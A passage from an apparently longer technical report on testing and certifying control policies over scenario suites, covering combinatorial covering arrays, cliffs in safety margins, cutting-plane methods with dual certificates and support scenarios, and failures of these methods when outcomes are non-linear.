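A covering approach in six dimensions needs many runs because it allows for failures that depend on the exact values of all six settings. *Combinatorial testing* assumes that each failure depends on only a few. The tester describes each scenario by a list of factors, such as weather and traffic, each with a small number of values. A trigger is a combination of values that makes the policy fail whatever values the other factors take. If every failure has a trigger of at most t factors, a set of runs that includes every combination of values of every t factors will expose a failure if the suite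 contains one. Such a set is called a *covering array*.

Weather (clear or rain), time (day or night) and traffic (sparse or dense) combine into eight scenarios, but four scenarios can include every pair of values from different factors.

| Run | Weather | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Sparse |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Dense |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Dense |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Sparse |

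To build the array, we start with the four combinations of weather and time, since any array must include them, and then fill in the traffic column. Clear weather must occur with both kinds of traffic, so run 1 gets sparse traffic and run 2 gets dense. Daytime must also occur with both, so run 3 gets dense traffic. The same is true of rain, so run 4 gets sparse traffic. Night then occurs with both as well.

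If all four runs pass and no failure needs more than two factors, all eight scenarios pass. But a car that fails only when rain, night and dense traffic occur together would pass all four runs, because that combination is not in the table.

The number of runs in an array grows slowly with the number of factors and fast with t. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a system with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ possible scenarios. It has 48,450,000 combinations of four values. Each run includes 4,845 of them, so 10,000 runs would be enough if no combination occurred twice. Some repetition is unavoidable, and they estimate about 20,000 runs in practice. With v values per factor, an array needs at least vᵗ runs, which here is 100 for pairs and a million for sets of six. For a fixed t, the number of runs grows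 roughly with the logarithm of the number of factors, whereas each added dimension multiplies the Lipschitz count.

### How many factors do real failures involve?

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also gathered data on real software. In 109 recalls of medical devices with enough detail to analyse, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and no flaw took more than four conditions to trigger. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none took more than six. They added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, where single values caused 67% of the failures and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%.

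NIST, whose researchers led much of this work, calls the pattern the interaction rule. In *Our Research Program*, it reports that all or nearly all of the failures in thousands of reports involved six factors or fewer. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, it describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive", and one of the studies listed there used errors that researchers had planted.

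The data also come only from failures that someone noticed. If a failure needs seven particular settings and each setting has ten values, a random scenario has a one in ten million chance of triggering it. Such failures could exist without appearing in any report. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo add that the method may be less suitable for software whose failures depend on the order of events. This is a concern for a driving policy or a long conversation.

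It is unclear how far the rule carries over to neural networks. Wan and Wang tried pairwise arrays on their 400 joint distortions, using four factors, which were the type and strength of the image distortion and the type and strength of the text distortion. With 25 runs per question, the arrays found only 53–57% of the Qwen questions that had a failure, while 25 runs at maximum strength found 65–68%. A pairwise array can miss a failure that occurs only with blur at level 1 and misread characters at level 2, because that failure depends on all four factors. If they had combined type and strength into one factor for images and one for text, the failure would depend on only two factors, but each would have 20 values, so covering every pair would take all 400 runs.

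Another approach uses results on simple combinations to predict results on complex ones. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) ran image and text classifiers with one or two distortions, then trained a second model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four. The error in overall accuracy was below 7%, and the method cut model calls by 60–80%. This is useful for estimating average performance, but it doesn't rule out failures. If a classifier always succeeded with one or two distortions and always failed with three, nothing in the second model's training data would indicate those failures.

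Choosing the factors adds another assumption, especially for language models. A 2026 post on the Foretellix CTO Blog applies vehicle-testing methods to AI safety and suggests that an evaluation might vary the kind of operation requested, who requests it and how the model should react. An array built on these factors would include every pair of their values but miss a failure that depends on the exact wording of the request.

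### Cliffs

A *cliff* is a place where a tiny change in the scenario turns a pass with a large margin into a failure. The margin jumps there, so in a continuous space no finite L is large enough for the Lipschitz method. The method can handle a margin that falls steadily through zero, because the margins shrink near the boundary and the balls shrink with them.

A driving policy's safety margin can drop sharply where the policy switches between manoeuvres. Suppose a car waits safely when an oncoming vehicle is 34 metres away, but at 35 metres it pulls out and misjudges the gap. The margin goes from comfortable to negative within a metre, or within a centimetre if the switch is that sharp. The car also passes the harder scenario and fails the easier one, which violates monotonicity. Li, Sifakis and colleagues found that failures around the switch from waiting to going were the most frequent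 kind in their tests. For one AI autopilot, Transfuser, these failures made up 71.5% of test cases at junctions with yield signs.

They also report that autopilots can pass a test and then fail it after the tester rotates all the vehicles on the map, even though every relative distance and speed stays the same. If the scenario description includes only those distances and speeds, the distance between the two scenarios is zero, so no L can account for their different margins.

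Collisions and resets cause jumps in the simulated world as well. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) derives a covering guarantee for learned simulators. Suppose a simulator and the real system both change by at most L per unit of distance, and they agree to within ε at a set of sample points. If every point in the region is within ρ of a sample point, the two differ by at most ε + 2Lρ anywhere in the region. The guarantee does not apply to a mode in which the system resets, because the rate of change there is unbounded, and the danger in the study lies in that mode.

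Changing a single character in a prompt can be enough to change whether a language model passes. Evaluators often put a few worked examples before a question, separated by a comma, a line break or some other character. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found that the choice of separator could change scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by up to 23% in either direction. The effect appeared in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families and did not shrink in larger models. Telling the model which separator to expect made it more robust, but this helps only with a kind of change the evaluator has anticipated.

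Text is discrete, so the slope between two different prompts is always finite, but the resulting bound can still be too loose to certify any new prompt. If distance is the number of changed characters, and one change can turn a pass with margin m into a failure, then the Lipschitz constant L must be greater than m. The ball around the passing prompt then has a radius of less than one character, so it contains only the prompt the auditor has already run.

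Covering arrays do not require neighbouring values to behave alike. But each setting can have only a few values, so a tester has to divide continuous settings into ranges, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out. If the tester treats all distances from 30 to 40 metres as one value and tests only 32 metres, they will miss an abrupt change in the policy's behaviour at 35.

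A tester who knows where a controller switches manoeuvres can split the scenario space at those points and cover each side separately. This can work for a controller whose code compares the gap with a fixed threshold. A neural network may switch manoeuvres without any such threshold in its code, so the tester would have to find the switching points by running it.

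## How can cutting planes let a few scenarios stand for the whole suite?

Ordering scenarios, covering the space and combinatorial testing all apply to a finished policy. A developer who is still choosing the parameters θ has another way to skip scenarios, provided that each scenario's margin is linear in θ. Passing scenario s then means satisfying one inequality:

a_s · θ ≥ b_s

Here a_s is a list of coefficients, one per parameter, b_s is a number, and the margin is g(θ, s) = a_s · θ − b_s. The developer wants the θ that minimizes the objective while satisfying all N inequalities. Most of these inequalities usually don't affect the answer, and *cutting-plane methods* search for the few that do.

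### A suite of four scenarios

Suppose a controller has two settings, x and y, and the developer wants to keep x + y low because high settings wear out the machine. Passing scenario A requires 2x + y ≥ 8, and passing scenario B requires x + 2y ≥ 10. With only these two scenarios, the best policy is x = 2 and y = 4, which gives x + y = 6. No policy that passes both can have a lower sum, because adding the two inequalities gives 3x + 3y ≥ 18, so x + y is at least 6.

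The suite also contains scenario C, which requires x + y ≥ 5, and scenario D, which requires 3x + y ≥ 12. The policy (2, 4) passes C with a margin of 1 but fails D with a margin of −2. The developer therefore adds D's inequality and solves the problem again.

| Scenarios in the solver | Cheapest policy | Cost | Margin on A | on B | on C | on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (2, 4) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
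| A, B, D | (2.8, 3.6) | 6.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |

The inequality from D is a *cut*. It rules out every policy with 3x + y below 12, including (2, 4). The new policy, (2.8, 3.6), passes all four scenarios, so the developer can stop. Deleting A would no longer change the answer.

For a larger suite, the loop has three steps:

1. Find the cheapest policy for the scenarios included so far.
2. Search the remaining scenarios for the one with the lowest margin under that policy.
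3. If that margin is zero or more, stop. Otherwise, add the scenario's inequality and return to step 1.

Step 2 is the *worst-case search*. If the suite is finite, the loop always ends, because the current policy satisfies every inequality already included and can fail only on a new scenario. The final policy also has the lowest cost for the whole suite. Adding requirements can never lower the minimum cost, so if the lowest-cost policy for a few scenarios passes all the others, no acceptable policy has a lower cost.

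### Tours and tangents

Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson used this method in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem* (1954) to find the shortest road tour of 49 American cities. They gave each of the 1,176 pairs of cities a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the tour goes directly between them. The tour connects each city directly to two others, so the numbers for all the pairs that include a given city must add up to 2.

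These conditions still allow several separate loops instead of one tour. To prevent that, at least two connections must link any group of cities to the rest. Each way of splitting the 49 cities into two groups gives one such inequality, and there are about 280 trillion ways, far too many to write down. Dantzig and colleagues added only some of the inequalities that their current solution violated, plus two other cuts justified by special arguments. They did the calculations by hand and proved that the shortest tour was 12,345 miles. According to a later commentary, also titled *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, the challenge in applying the method to other problems of this kind is finding cuts quickly.

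In 1960, Kelley published a version of the cutting-plane method for curved functions. Wolfe's *Accelerating the Cutting Plane Method for Nonlinear Programming* (1961) describes it as linear programming applied to a series of local linear approximations. The method works for a margin that is concave in θ, meaning its graph never rises above any of its tangents. Wherever a tangent is negative, the margin is negative too, so a developer can cut away every such θ without losing a policy that passes.

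For example, suppose the margin is 4 − θ², so positive settings pass up to θ = 2. At θ = 3, the margin is −5 and the slope is −6. The tangent there reaches zero at about 2.17, so the first cut removes every setting above that. A second tangent, drawn at 2.17, lowers the limit to about 2.006. More recently, *An optimal variant of Kelley's cutting-plane method* (Teboulle, 2016) gave a version that converges at the best possible rate for convex functions with bounded slope.

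### Proof that a skipped scenario passes

In the example, the solver never used scenario C. Adding one third of A's inequality to one third of B's gives x + y ≥ 6, while C requires only x + y ≥ 5. Any policy that passes A and B therefore passes C with a margin of at least 1.

The same method shows why A stopped mattering once D was included. Multiplying B's inequality by 0.2 and D's by 0.6 and adding the results gives 2x + y ≥ 9.2, while A requires only 2x + y ≥ 8.

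In general, a skipped scenario s must pass if there are weights λ_i, all zero or more, for the included scenarios such that

Σ λ_i a_i = a_s and Σ λ_i b_i ≥ b_s

These weights are a *dual certificate*. A solver can find them by minimizing a_s · θ over all policies that pass the included scenarios, and anyone can then check them by multiplying and adding. *Farkas' lemma*, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such weights exist whenever at least one policy passes all the included scenarios and every such policy also passes s.

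A scenario can also pass under the final policy without having a dual certificate. Suppose a fifth scenario, E, requires x ≥ 2. The final policy, (2.8, 3.6), passes E, but (0, 12) fails it despite passing A, B and D. The developer can still certify the final policy on E just by putting its settings into E's inequality. Anyone who later changes the settings would have to check E again, whereas C will pass as long as A and B do.

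*Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction and Scenario Approximation for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Khosravi, 2024) studies how many scenarios such arguments can remove. It considers decisions with a linear objective in each scenario, such as the total travel time of a route chosen before the traffic is known. Each scenario lists the travel time on every road, and the planner wants the route with the lowest worst-case time. A reduced list of scenarios is good enough if it gives every allowed decision the same worst-case objective value as the full list.

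They give four tests for whether a reduced list is good enough, and illustrate them on 30 random scenarios with two costs each.

| Condition for leaving out a scenario | Scenarios kept out of 30 |
|---|---|
| One kept scenario is at least as high in both costs | 8 |
| A weighted average of kept scenarios is at least as high in both costs | 6 |
| One kept scenario is at least as costly for every allowed decision | 4 |
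| For each allowed decision, some kept scenario is at least as costly | 2 |

The ordering by difficulty used for monotonicity requires one scenario to be at least as high as another in both costs. The weights in a weighted average work like those in a dual certificate. Considering which decisions are allowed rules out the most scenarios, because a scenario that would be the worst only for a forbidden decision can be left out.

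Finding the smallest good list of scenarios is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large suite. Fairbrother and colleagues prove this using the set cover problem, where the goal is to cover a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Each scenario acts as a set that covers the decisions for which it is the worst case. The cutting-plane loop avoids having to find the smallest list because it needs only enough scenarios to find one good policy, not a list that works for every decision.

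### At most d scenarios decide the answer

A *support scenario* is one whose removal would change the policy the developer ends up with. In the four-scenario example, only B and D are support scenarios. With d parameters and linear margins, there can be at most d support scenarios, however large the suite is. The example has two settings, so it can have at most two support scenarios.

This follows from *Helly's theorem*, which applies to convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then a single point is common to all of them.

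Helly's theorem applies here to the sets of policies that pass each scenario, together with the set of policies that cost less than the lowest cost at which any policy passes every scenario. All these sets are convex, and by definition no policy is in all of them. The theorem then says that some d + 1 or fewer of the sets have no policy in common. The low-cost set must be one of these, since at least one policy passes every scenario. So at most d scenarios are enough to rule out every lower-cost policy, and the developer could delete all the others at once and the chosen policy would still have the lowest cost.

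In the example, B and D are enough to show that the cost can't be below 6.4. Adding 0.4 times B's inequality to 0.2 times D's gives x + y ≥ 6.4.

If several policies tie for the best objective value, the developer needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the one with the lowest x² + y². The limit still holds with this rule because the policies it ranks above the chosen one also form a convex set.

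For a policy with ten parameters and a suite of 100,000 scenarios, at most ten scenarios determine the result. The developer does not know in advance which ones, and the loop may include others that later turn out not to matter, as it did with A. The limit of ten can fail when margins are not linear in θ.

### How many rounds the loop needs

A finite suite of N scenarios guarantees only that the loop ends within N rounds, which is little help when N is a million. *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) proves a limit on the number of rounds that depends on the number of parameters instead, and it applies even when there are infinitely many scenarios.

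They were looking for a *control Lyapunov function*, which works like a measure of a machine's energy. It is zero at the state where the machine should come to rest. In every other state it is positive, and some allowed control action lowers it. With such a function, an engineer can build a controller that keeps lowering its value until the machine comes to rest.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan write the function as a weighted sum of r fixed functions, such as squares and products of positions and speeds. The r weights are the parameters, and each state of the machine is a scenario. In a given state, the requirement that the function be positive is linear in the weights, but the requirement that some action lower it is not, because the developer may choose among many actions, each with its own inequality. To make the second requirement linear, they use an existing but slow controller to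 pick an action in that state, and require the function to fall under that action.

If the slow controller's output is bad, the loop may fail to find a function, but it won't accept a wrong one, because the search checks each proposed function against the original conditions.

In the four-scenario example, the solver always proposed the policy that minimised the objective, which lies at a corner of the region that the inequalities allow. A new cut might then remove only a small part of the region. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan have no objective to minimise, so they can propose a point in the middle. Each round, they propose the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. If the search finds a failure, the cut removes the centre and everything on one side of it.

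By a theorem the paper cites, each cut removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. (This is slightly too strong for r = 2, since a line through the centre of a triangle can leave five ninths of its area, but that does not change how the limit grows with r.) If the starting region has no more volume than a ball of radius Δ, then after k cuts the remaining volume is at most (1 − 1/r)ᵏ times that of the ball.

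The proof also needs a *robustness assumption*. There must be a set of weights that works with some room to spare, so that all weights within a distance δ of it work too. More precisely, they must all be compatible with the slow controller's actions. No cut can then remove any part of this ball of radius δ, so the remaining region can never become smaller than the ball. In r dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the radius to the power r, so the loop must succeed before (1 − 1/r)ᵏ Δʳ falls below δʳ. Solving for k gives the maximum number of rounds:

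k = r ln(Δ/δ) / (−ln(1 − 1/r)) ≤ r² ln(Δ/δ)

The number of rounds therefore grows no faster than the square of the number of parameters, or O(r²). If Δ is 1,000 times δ, the limit is about 656 rounds for ten parameters and 2,700 for twenty.

If the region becomes smaller than the ball and the search has still found a failure every time, no solution with that much room exists. There may still be one with less room, which a developer can look for by choosing a smaller δ. The limit depends on δ only through its logarithm, so making δ a thousand times smaller just doubles the limit in this example.

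The longer version, *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018), improves the limit to O(r) by measuring the volume of the largest ellipsoid instead of the region's volume. Each cut reduces the ellipsoid's volume to at most eight ninths of what it was, whatever r is. With the same ratio of Δ to δ, the limit is about 1,170 rounds for twenty parameters. The ellipsoid's volume is also easy to calculate, while calculating the region's exact volume becomes impractical in many dimensions.

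In the 2017 experiments, the loop took between 31 and 536 rounds. Four systems with ten weights took 32 to 85 rounds, a model of a hovering fan with 21 weights took 213, and a model of two bicycles with 36 weights took 536, which ran for about five hours on a laptop. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan also found that choosing the most badly violated condition greatly reduced the number of rounds, though they could not prove a better upper limit on that number.

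*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab et al., 2020) uses a different centre that is easier to combine with matrix inequalities. The parameters form an n × n matrix, and the loop finds a solution within O(n³/ε²) rounds if the valid matrices include a ball of radius ε. The paper gives no limit on the number of rounds if no valid matrix exists.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the time per round also depended on how they described the system to the search program. For a small control system with 211 operating regions, the loop needed only 14 rounds but took 73 minutes. With a different description of the same system, it needed 20 rounds but took about six minutes.

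### The method saves solver work, but not always runs

The limits on rounds do not limit the number of runs, because every round includes a search of the whole suite. If the tester searches by running the current policy on each remaining scenario, a single round on a suite of 100,000 takes nearly 100,000 runs. The method then reduces the number of inequalities the solver handles without reducing the amount of simulation. Even the last round, in which the search finds no failure, requires this many runs, and the claim about the suite is only as reliable as that search.

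One run is also not enough to find a scenario's inequality. Suppose the developer did not know D's inequality and ran the policy (2, 4) on D. The margin would be −2, which fits the requirement 3x + y ≥ 12 but also fits x + y ≥ 8 and y ≥ 6. These inequalities rule out different policies, so the margin at (2, 4) is not enough to determine which other policies a cut should exclude.

If the developer knows that the margin is linear in two parameters, three runs are enough to find its formula on a scenario. On scenario D, the policies (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have margins of −12, −9 and −11. Raising x by one adds 3 to the margin and raising y by one adds 1, so the margin is 3x + y − 12. With d parameters, the developer needs d + 1 runs per scenario. For ten parameters and 100,000 scenarios, that is 1.1 million runs, eleven times as many as running one finished policy on every scenario.

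Cutting planes therefore save runs only if the developer already knows the inequalities or can get them with less work than running the scenarios. In the route-planning example, the recorded travel times are the coefficients, so a computer can calculate a route's time under every traffic record without anyone driving it. For a controller with known equations, an optimisation program can search for the worst state, as Chen and colleagues do, instead of simulating one state after another. If the margin is concave in θ and the simulator can calculate slopes as well as margins, one run gives a tangent and therefore a valid cut, but the search still has to find a scenario worth running.

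One run does give a half-space if the parameters don't affect the run. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) use this in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* to study a finished neural-network controller. They leave the network unchanged and adjust only the energy-like function used to prove that the system comes to rest.

Suppose the state has two coordinates and the function is p times the square of the first plus q times the square of the second. A simulation shows the controller moving the system from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The function has to fall, so 4p + q must be less than p + 4q. This one step rules out every function with p ≥ q. Changing p or q does not change where the system goes, so the developer can reuse the step to check any function of this form. If the developer changed the network's weights, the system might move somewhere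 else, and the recorded step would no longer apply.

### Where outcomes really are linear

Choosing at random between finished policies makes average outcomes linear. Suppose a developer has five policies and selects one at the start of each run, with probabilities w₁ to w₅. The average margin on scenario s is then

w₁g₁(s) + w₂g₂(s) + … + w₅g₅(s)

where g₁(s) is the first policy's margin, and so on. Five runs, one with each policy, give the coefficients. If the developer has already run all five policies on the whole suite, the old results are enough to check any set of probabilities. The five probabilities add up to 1, so only four are free, and at most four scenarios can support the optimum.

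The certificate then covers only the average margin, so individual runs can still fail. If one policy has a margin of 3 on a scenario and another has −1, choosing each half the time gives an average margin of 1, but half the runs fail. The developer can instead require that the chance of failure on each scenario be at most, say, 5%, a constraint that is also linear in the probabilities of choosing each policy. If no run may ever fail, mixing policies doesn't help, because every policy that might be chosen has to pass every scenario.

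Weighted sums of fixed functions are also linear in their weights, as in the search for a control Lyapunov function, and a controller can have the same form. Suppose it calculates a steering command as θ₁ times the car's distance from the centre of the lane plus θ₂ times its heading error. If the distance is 0.5 and the heading error is 0.1, requiring the command to be at least 0.2 gives the linear constraint 0.5θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ ≥ 0.2. A requirement on the car's position several steps later usually isn't linear in θ₁ and θ₂, because each command changes the state that the next one depends on, so the parameters end up multiplying each other.

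In a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities, a developer can avoid this problem by choosing *visit frequencies* instead of the policy's parameters. A visit frequency is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state. The frequencies must satisfy linear balance conditions, because the system must enter a state before it can act there. Expected totals, such as travel time or the number of near misses, are also linear in the frequencies.

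For example, suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction 100 times a day and can take a short route or a long one. The short route averages 0.02 near misses per trip, and the long route averages 0.005. If the robot takes the short route u times a day, a limit of one near miss a day requires 0.02u + 0.005(100 − u) ≤ 1, so u can be at most 33.3. The developer turns this maximum back into a policy by having the robot take the short route one third of the time.

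Each further requirement on the same robot, such as a limit on battery use or noise, would add another linear inequality. The developer could treat each requirement as a scenario and use the cutting-plane loop without running the robot, because the transition probabilities are known. This works only if all the scenarios share the same transition probabilities. If ice on the short route sometimes forces the robot to turn back, the robot reaches the junction more than 100 times a day, and the same policy has different visit frequencies on icy and dry days. The developer then needs a separate set of frequencies for each kind of day. For both sets to come from one policy, the robot must take the short route in the same proportion on both days, which is not a linear condition on the frequencies.

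## What goes wrong when outcomes are not linear in the policy?

With linear margins, if two policies pass a scenario, every policy between them passes it too. Cutting planes depend on this property, and many controllers lack it. Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2025), in *Bounded-Error Policy Optimization for Mixed Discrete-Continuous MDPs via Constraint Generation*, show how easily it fails. Suppose a machine is at position s and each command moves it by w times its current position, where w is the only parameter. After one step it is at (1 + w)s, and after ten it is at (1 + w)¹⁰s. The outcome after ten steps is a degree-ten polynomial in w, even though each command is linear in the position.

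If the machine starts at 1 and must be at 4 or beyond after two steps, w = 1 works, because the machine moves to 2 and then to 4. Setting w = −3 also works, because the machine moves to −2 and then to 4. But w = −1, halfway between the two, leaves the machine at 0.

### A cut that deletes good policies

Suppose a car has to steer round an obstacle straight ahead. The policy's only parameter, θ, is how far the car moves sideways, negative for left and positive for right. The car avoids the obstacle if |θ| ≥ 1, so the margin is |θ| − 1. The policies θ = −1 and θ = +1 both pass, but their average, θ = 0, hits the obstacle.

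Suppose the developer runs the policy θ = 0.2. The margin is −0.8 and its slope is 1, so the tangent reaches zero at θ = 1. A cut based on this tangent keeps only θ ≥ 1, which removes every passing policy on the left. At θ = −3, for example, the tangent gives a margin of −4, but the true margin is 2. Tangent cuts are safe for a concave margin, but they fail here because this margin lies above its tangents.

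The deleted policies may be the only good ones. If a second scenario has a wall on the right and requires θ ≤ 0.5, no policy satisfies both this requirement and the cut θ ≥ 1. The solver reports that the task is impossible, although θ = −1 passes both scenarios. A developer who started from θ = −0.2 would have got the cut θ ≤ −1 instead and found that policy.

A bad cut does not lead to a false certificate for the final policy, as long as the loop still ends by checking that policy on every scenario. But the developer can no longer claim that no policy with a better objective value passes. If the solver finds no policy, the developer also cannot conclude that none passes. Dual certificates built on such cuts are unreliable because a policy can pass a scenario while violating the inequality meant to represent it.

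### When every scenario is a support scenario

Non-linear margins can also remove the limit on the number of support scenarios. Suppose θ is a motor's speed, which can't be negative, and the developer wants to keep it as low as possible. Each of N scenarios puts a different load on the motor and makes it shake within one band of speeds. Scenario 1 rules out speeds from 0 up to 1, scenario 2 rules out 1 up to 2, and so on up to scenario N. The lowest speed that passes them all is N.

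Deleting scenario 40 lets speeds between 39 and 40 pass, so the lowest passing speed drops to 39. Deleting any other scenario also lowers it, so all N are support scenarios even though the policy has only one parameter. If each scenario instead set a minimum speed, θ ≥ b_s, the highest minimum alone would determine the lowest passing speed.

The loop is slow for the same reason. It tries speed 0, which fails scenario 1, then speed 1, which fails scenario 2, and so on, so it needs N rounds to reach the answer. A better worst-case search would not help, because exactly one scenario fails at each speed the loop tries. With 100,000 scenarios, the loop takes about five billion runs if the search runs each new policy on every scenario not yet included. With minimum speeds, by contrast, the first search finds the highest minimum, so one cut is enough.

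*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (Geng, Xie and Modarresi, 2019) reports an extreme case from earlier research in which, again, every scenario is a support scenario. Statistical guarantees for a chosen policy often use an upper limit on the number of support scenarios. If that limit is N, the total number of scenarios, the guarantee is useless because it shows only that the chance of an excessive failure rate is at most 1. A limit that is below N but still too high increases the number of scenarios required. For scheduling power stations, the paper cites a finding that loose limits require 1,000 to 10,000 times more scenarios than necessary.

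The number of support scenarios can also be misleadingly low. If two scenarios forbid each band of speeds, deleting either one changes nothing, because the other still forbids the band. There are no support scenarios, yet the answer still depends on N scenarios, one for each band. Duplicates can cause this with linear margins too, but Geng and colleagues describe the problem as common when margins are not convex. They call the smallest group of scenarios that gives the same result an *essential set*. The only fully general way they know to find one is to try every subset, which for 20 scenarios means solving about a million non-convex problems.

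Some non-convex problems still have few support scenarios. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach*, study which power stations to switch on for the next day. The on-off choices make the problem non-convex, but the scenarios are errors in the forecasts of demand and wind, and these affect only how much power the stations must supply. In any one hour, enough power for the largest shortfall is enough for all the others, so a one-hour problem has at most one support scenario. Over 24 hours, the largest shortfall may come from a different scenario each hour, so there can be up to 24 support scenarios. Geng and Xie point out that the standard guarantee uses convexity only to limit the number of support scenarios, so a limit found in another way also works. Other statistical certificates do not require convexity.

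### Runs that give only pass or fail

A tangent cut requires a margin with a slope, but many graders return only pass or fail. If the developer learns only that the car crashed at θ = 0.2, the run rules out that policy and no other. Trying nearby policies doesn't help much because the car also crashes at 0.19 and 0.21, so the slope is zero and the developer can't tell whether to raise or lower θ.

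Even when the developer knows that the passing policies form a convex set, one failure isn't enough to make a cut. With two parameters, the failure shows that all the passing policies lie on one side of some line through the failed policy, but that line could point in any direction. This is the usual situation with language models, where the grader marks a reply as harmful or harmless. A harmful reply shows that the current weights fail on that prompt, but it doesn't identify a half-space of weights that fail.

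A numerical margin can have the same problem if it jumps as θ changes, as it does at a cliff in the scenario space. The slope on one side of the jump can't be used to predict the margin on the other.

### One policy for several decision processes

Describing a policy by its visit frequencies makes outcomes linear in a single Markov decision process, but this stops working when one policy has to serve several processes. Suppose a delivery robot comes to two junctions in turn. It goes left with probability x at the first and y at the second, and a wrong turn ends the trip. To reach the customer, it must turn left twice on dry days and right twice on icy days, but it can't tell which kind of day it is. Its chance of success is xy on a dry day and (1 − x)(1 − y) on an icy one.

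If 60% of days are dry, always turning left succeeds 60% of the time and always turning right succeeds 40% of the time. Tossing a coin at each junction, which is halfway between these policies, succeeds only 25% of the time. A developer who starts with right–right and tries changing one turn at a time gets stuck there, because left–right and right–left never succeed. Reaching the better policy, left–left, requires changing both turns at once.

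Steimle, Kaufman and Denton prove in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* that finding the single policy with the highest weighted average result across several processes is NP-hard, which makes it no easier than finding the smallest good list of scenarios. They applied the model to preventive treatment for blood pressure and cholesterol, where doctors need one treatment plan even though published risk models disagree.

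With a single process, by contrast, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time. In a dissertation on the same models, Steimle explains that this problem breaks into separate pieces because the best action depends only on the current state and the time. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) also lists the single-process problem with a fixed number of steps as solvable in polynomial time. With several processes, the best policy may have to depend on earlier states as well, because they can help identify the real process.

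The hardness result is about the worst case, and a developer can solve a two-junction problem by hand. But the number of fixed policies doubles with each extra junction, from 1,024 at ten junctions to about a quadrillion at fifty.

Many developers therefore accept an approximate answer. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) describes a method that improves the policy step by step, giving more weight at each state to the processes most likely to have led there. The method never does worse than an earlier one by Steimle and colleagues, and it did substantially better than existing methods on several benchmarks. However, it guarantees only a local maximum, such as right–right in the robot example.

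Another approach assumes that every transition takes its own worst-case probability, independently of the others. This makes the problem tractable again, but Steimle notes that the resulting policies can be too cautious, because they guard against all the worst cases occurring together. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) gives the example of a drone that the wind may push left or right into an obstacle, but probably not both. In one of the paper's drone tests, this approach could guarantee a success probability of only 6.5%, compared with 19.5% for a policy that treated each wind condition as a whole.

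Knowing which process applies avoids the conflict, because the policy can then be made for that process. In the same test, an earlier method computed a separate policy for each wind condition. Its promised level was 30.1%, and the policies missed it in only 0.3% of new wind conditions. When Rickard and colleagues instead used a policy made for a different wind condition, it missed that level in 74.9% of new conditions.

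### Splitting the search into branches

In the steering example, a developer who knows that the car can pass on either side can replace the bad cut with two searches. After the crash at θ = 0.2, one search requires θ ≥ 1 and the other requires θ ≤ −1. Each search has only linear inequalities, so cutting planes work again. With the wall on the right, the first search has no solution, and the second finds θ = −1.

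*Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) applies this idea to machines that switch between several sets of linear equations. As in the cutting-plane examples, the goal is to find an energy-like function that proves the machine comes to rest. Here the function is the maximum of m linear functions, so its graph consists of m flat pieces.

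A counterexample is a state where one piece is the highest but is not both positive and falling. The algorithm can correct this in m ways, either by raising one of the other m − 1 pieces above the faulty one at that state or by requiring the faulty piece to be positive and falling there. Each correction is linear in the coefficients of the pieces, so the algorithm opens m branches and adds a different correction to each. If a candidate from any branch passes all the checks, the proof is complete. If every branch runs out of candidates, no function of this kind with m pieces exists.

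The basic algorithm may never finish. Berger and Sankaranarayanan therefore drop a branch when its remaining region is too small to contain a ball of radius ε. In the other branches, they propose the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, as Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan do for linear conditions. The search then always ends, but if it finds nothing, a function with less room for error could still exist.

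Branching can require a lot of computation because each new level can multiply the number of branches by m. For a machine with two coordinates and a function with two pieces, which has four coefficients, Berger and Sankaranarayanan's formula limits the tree to 64 levels when ε is 0.01. Linear conditions would require at most 64 rounds, but the tree could have 2⁶⁵ nodes, or about 37 quintillion. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even for two pieces, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely.

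Their examples took far less work than this. They found an eight-piece function in about 60 seconds on a laptop, using the centre of the largest ball instead of the ellipsoid, which is faster but has weaker guarantees. In another example, a four-piece function worked for an oscillator, and they prove that no polynomial function would. But both machines have only two coordinates, and the limit grows exponentially with the number of coordinates as well as the number of pieces.

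### Solvers that keep the true inequality

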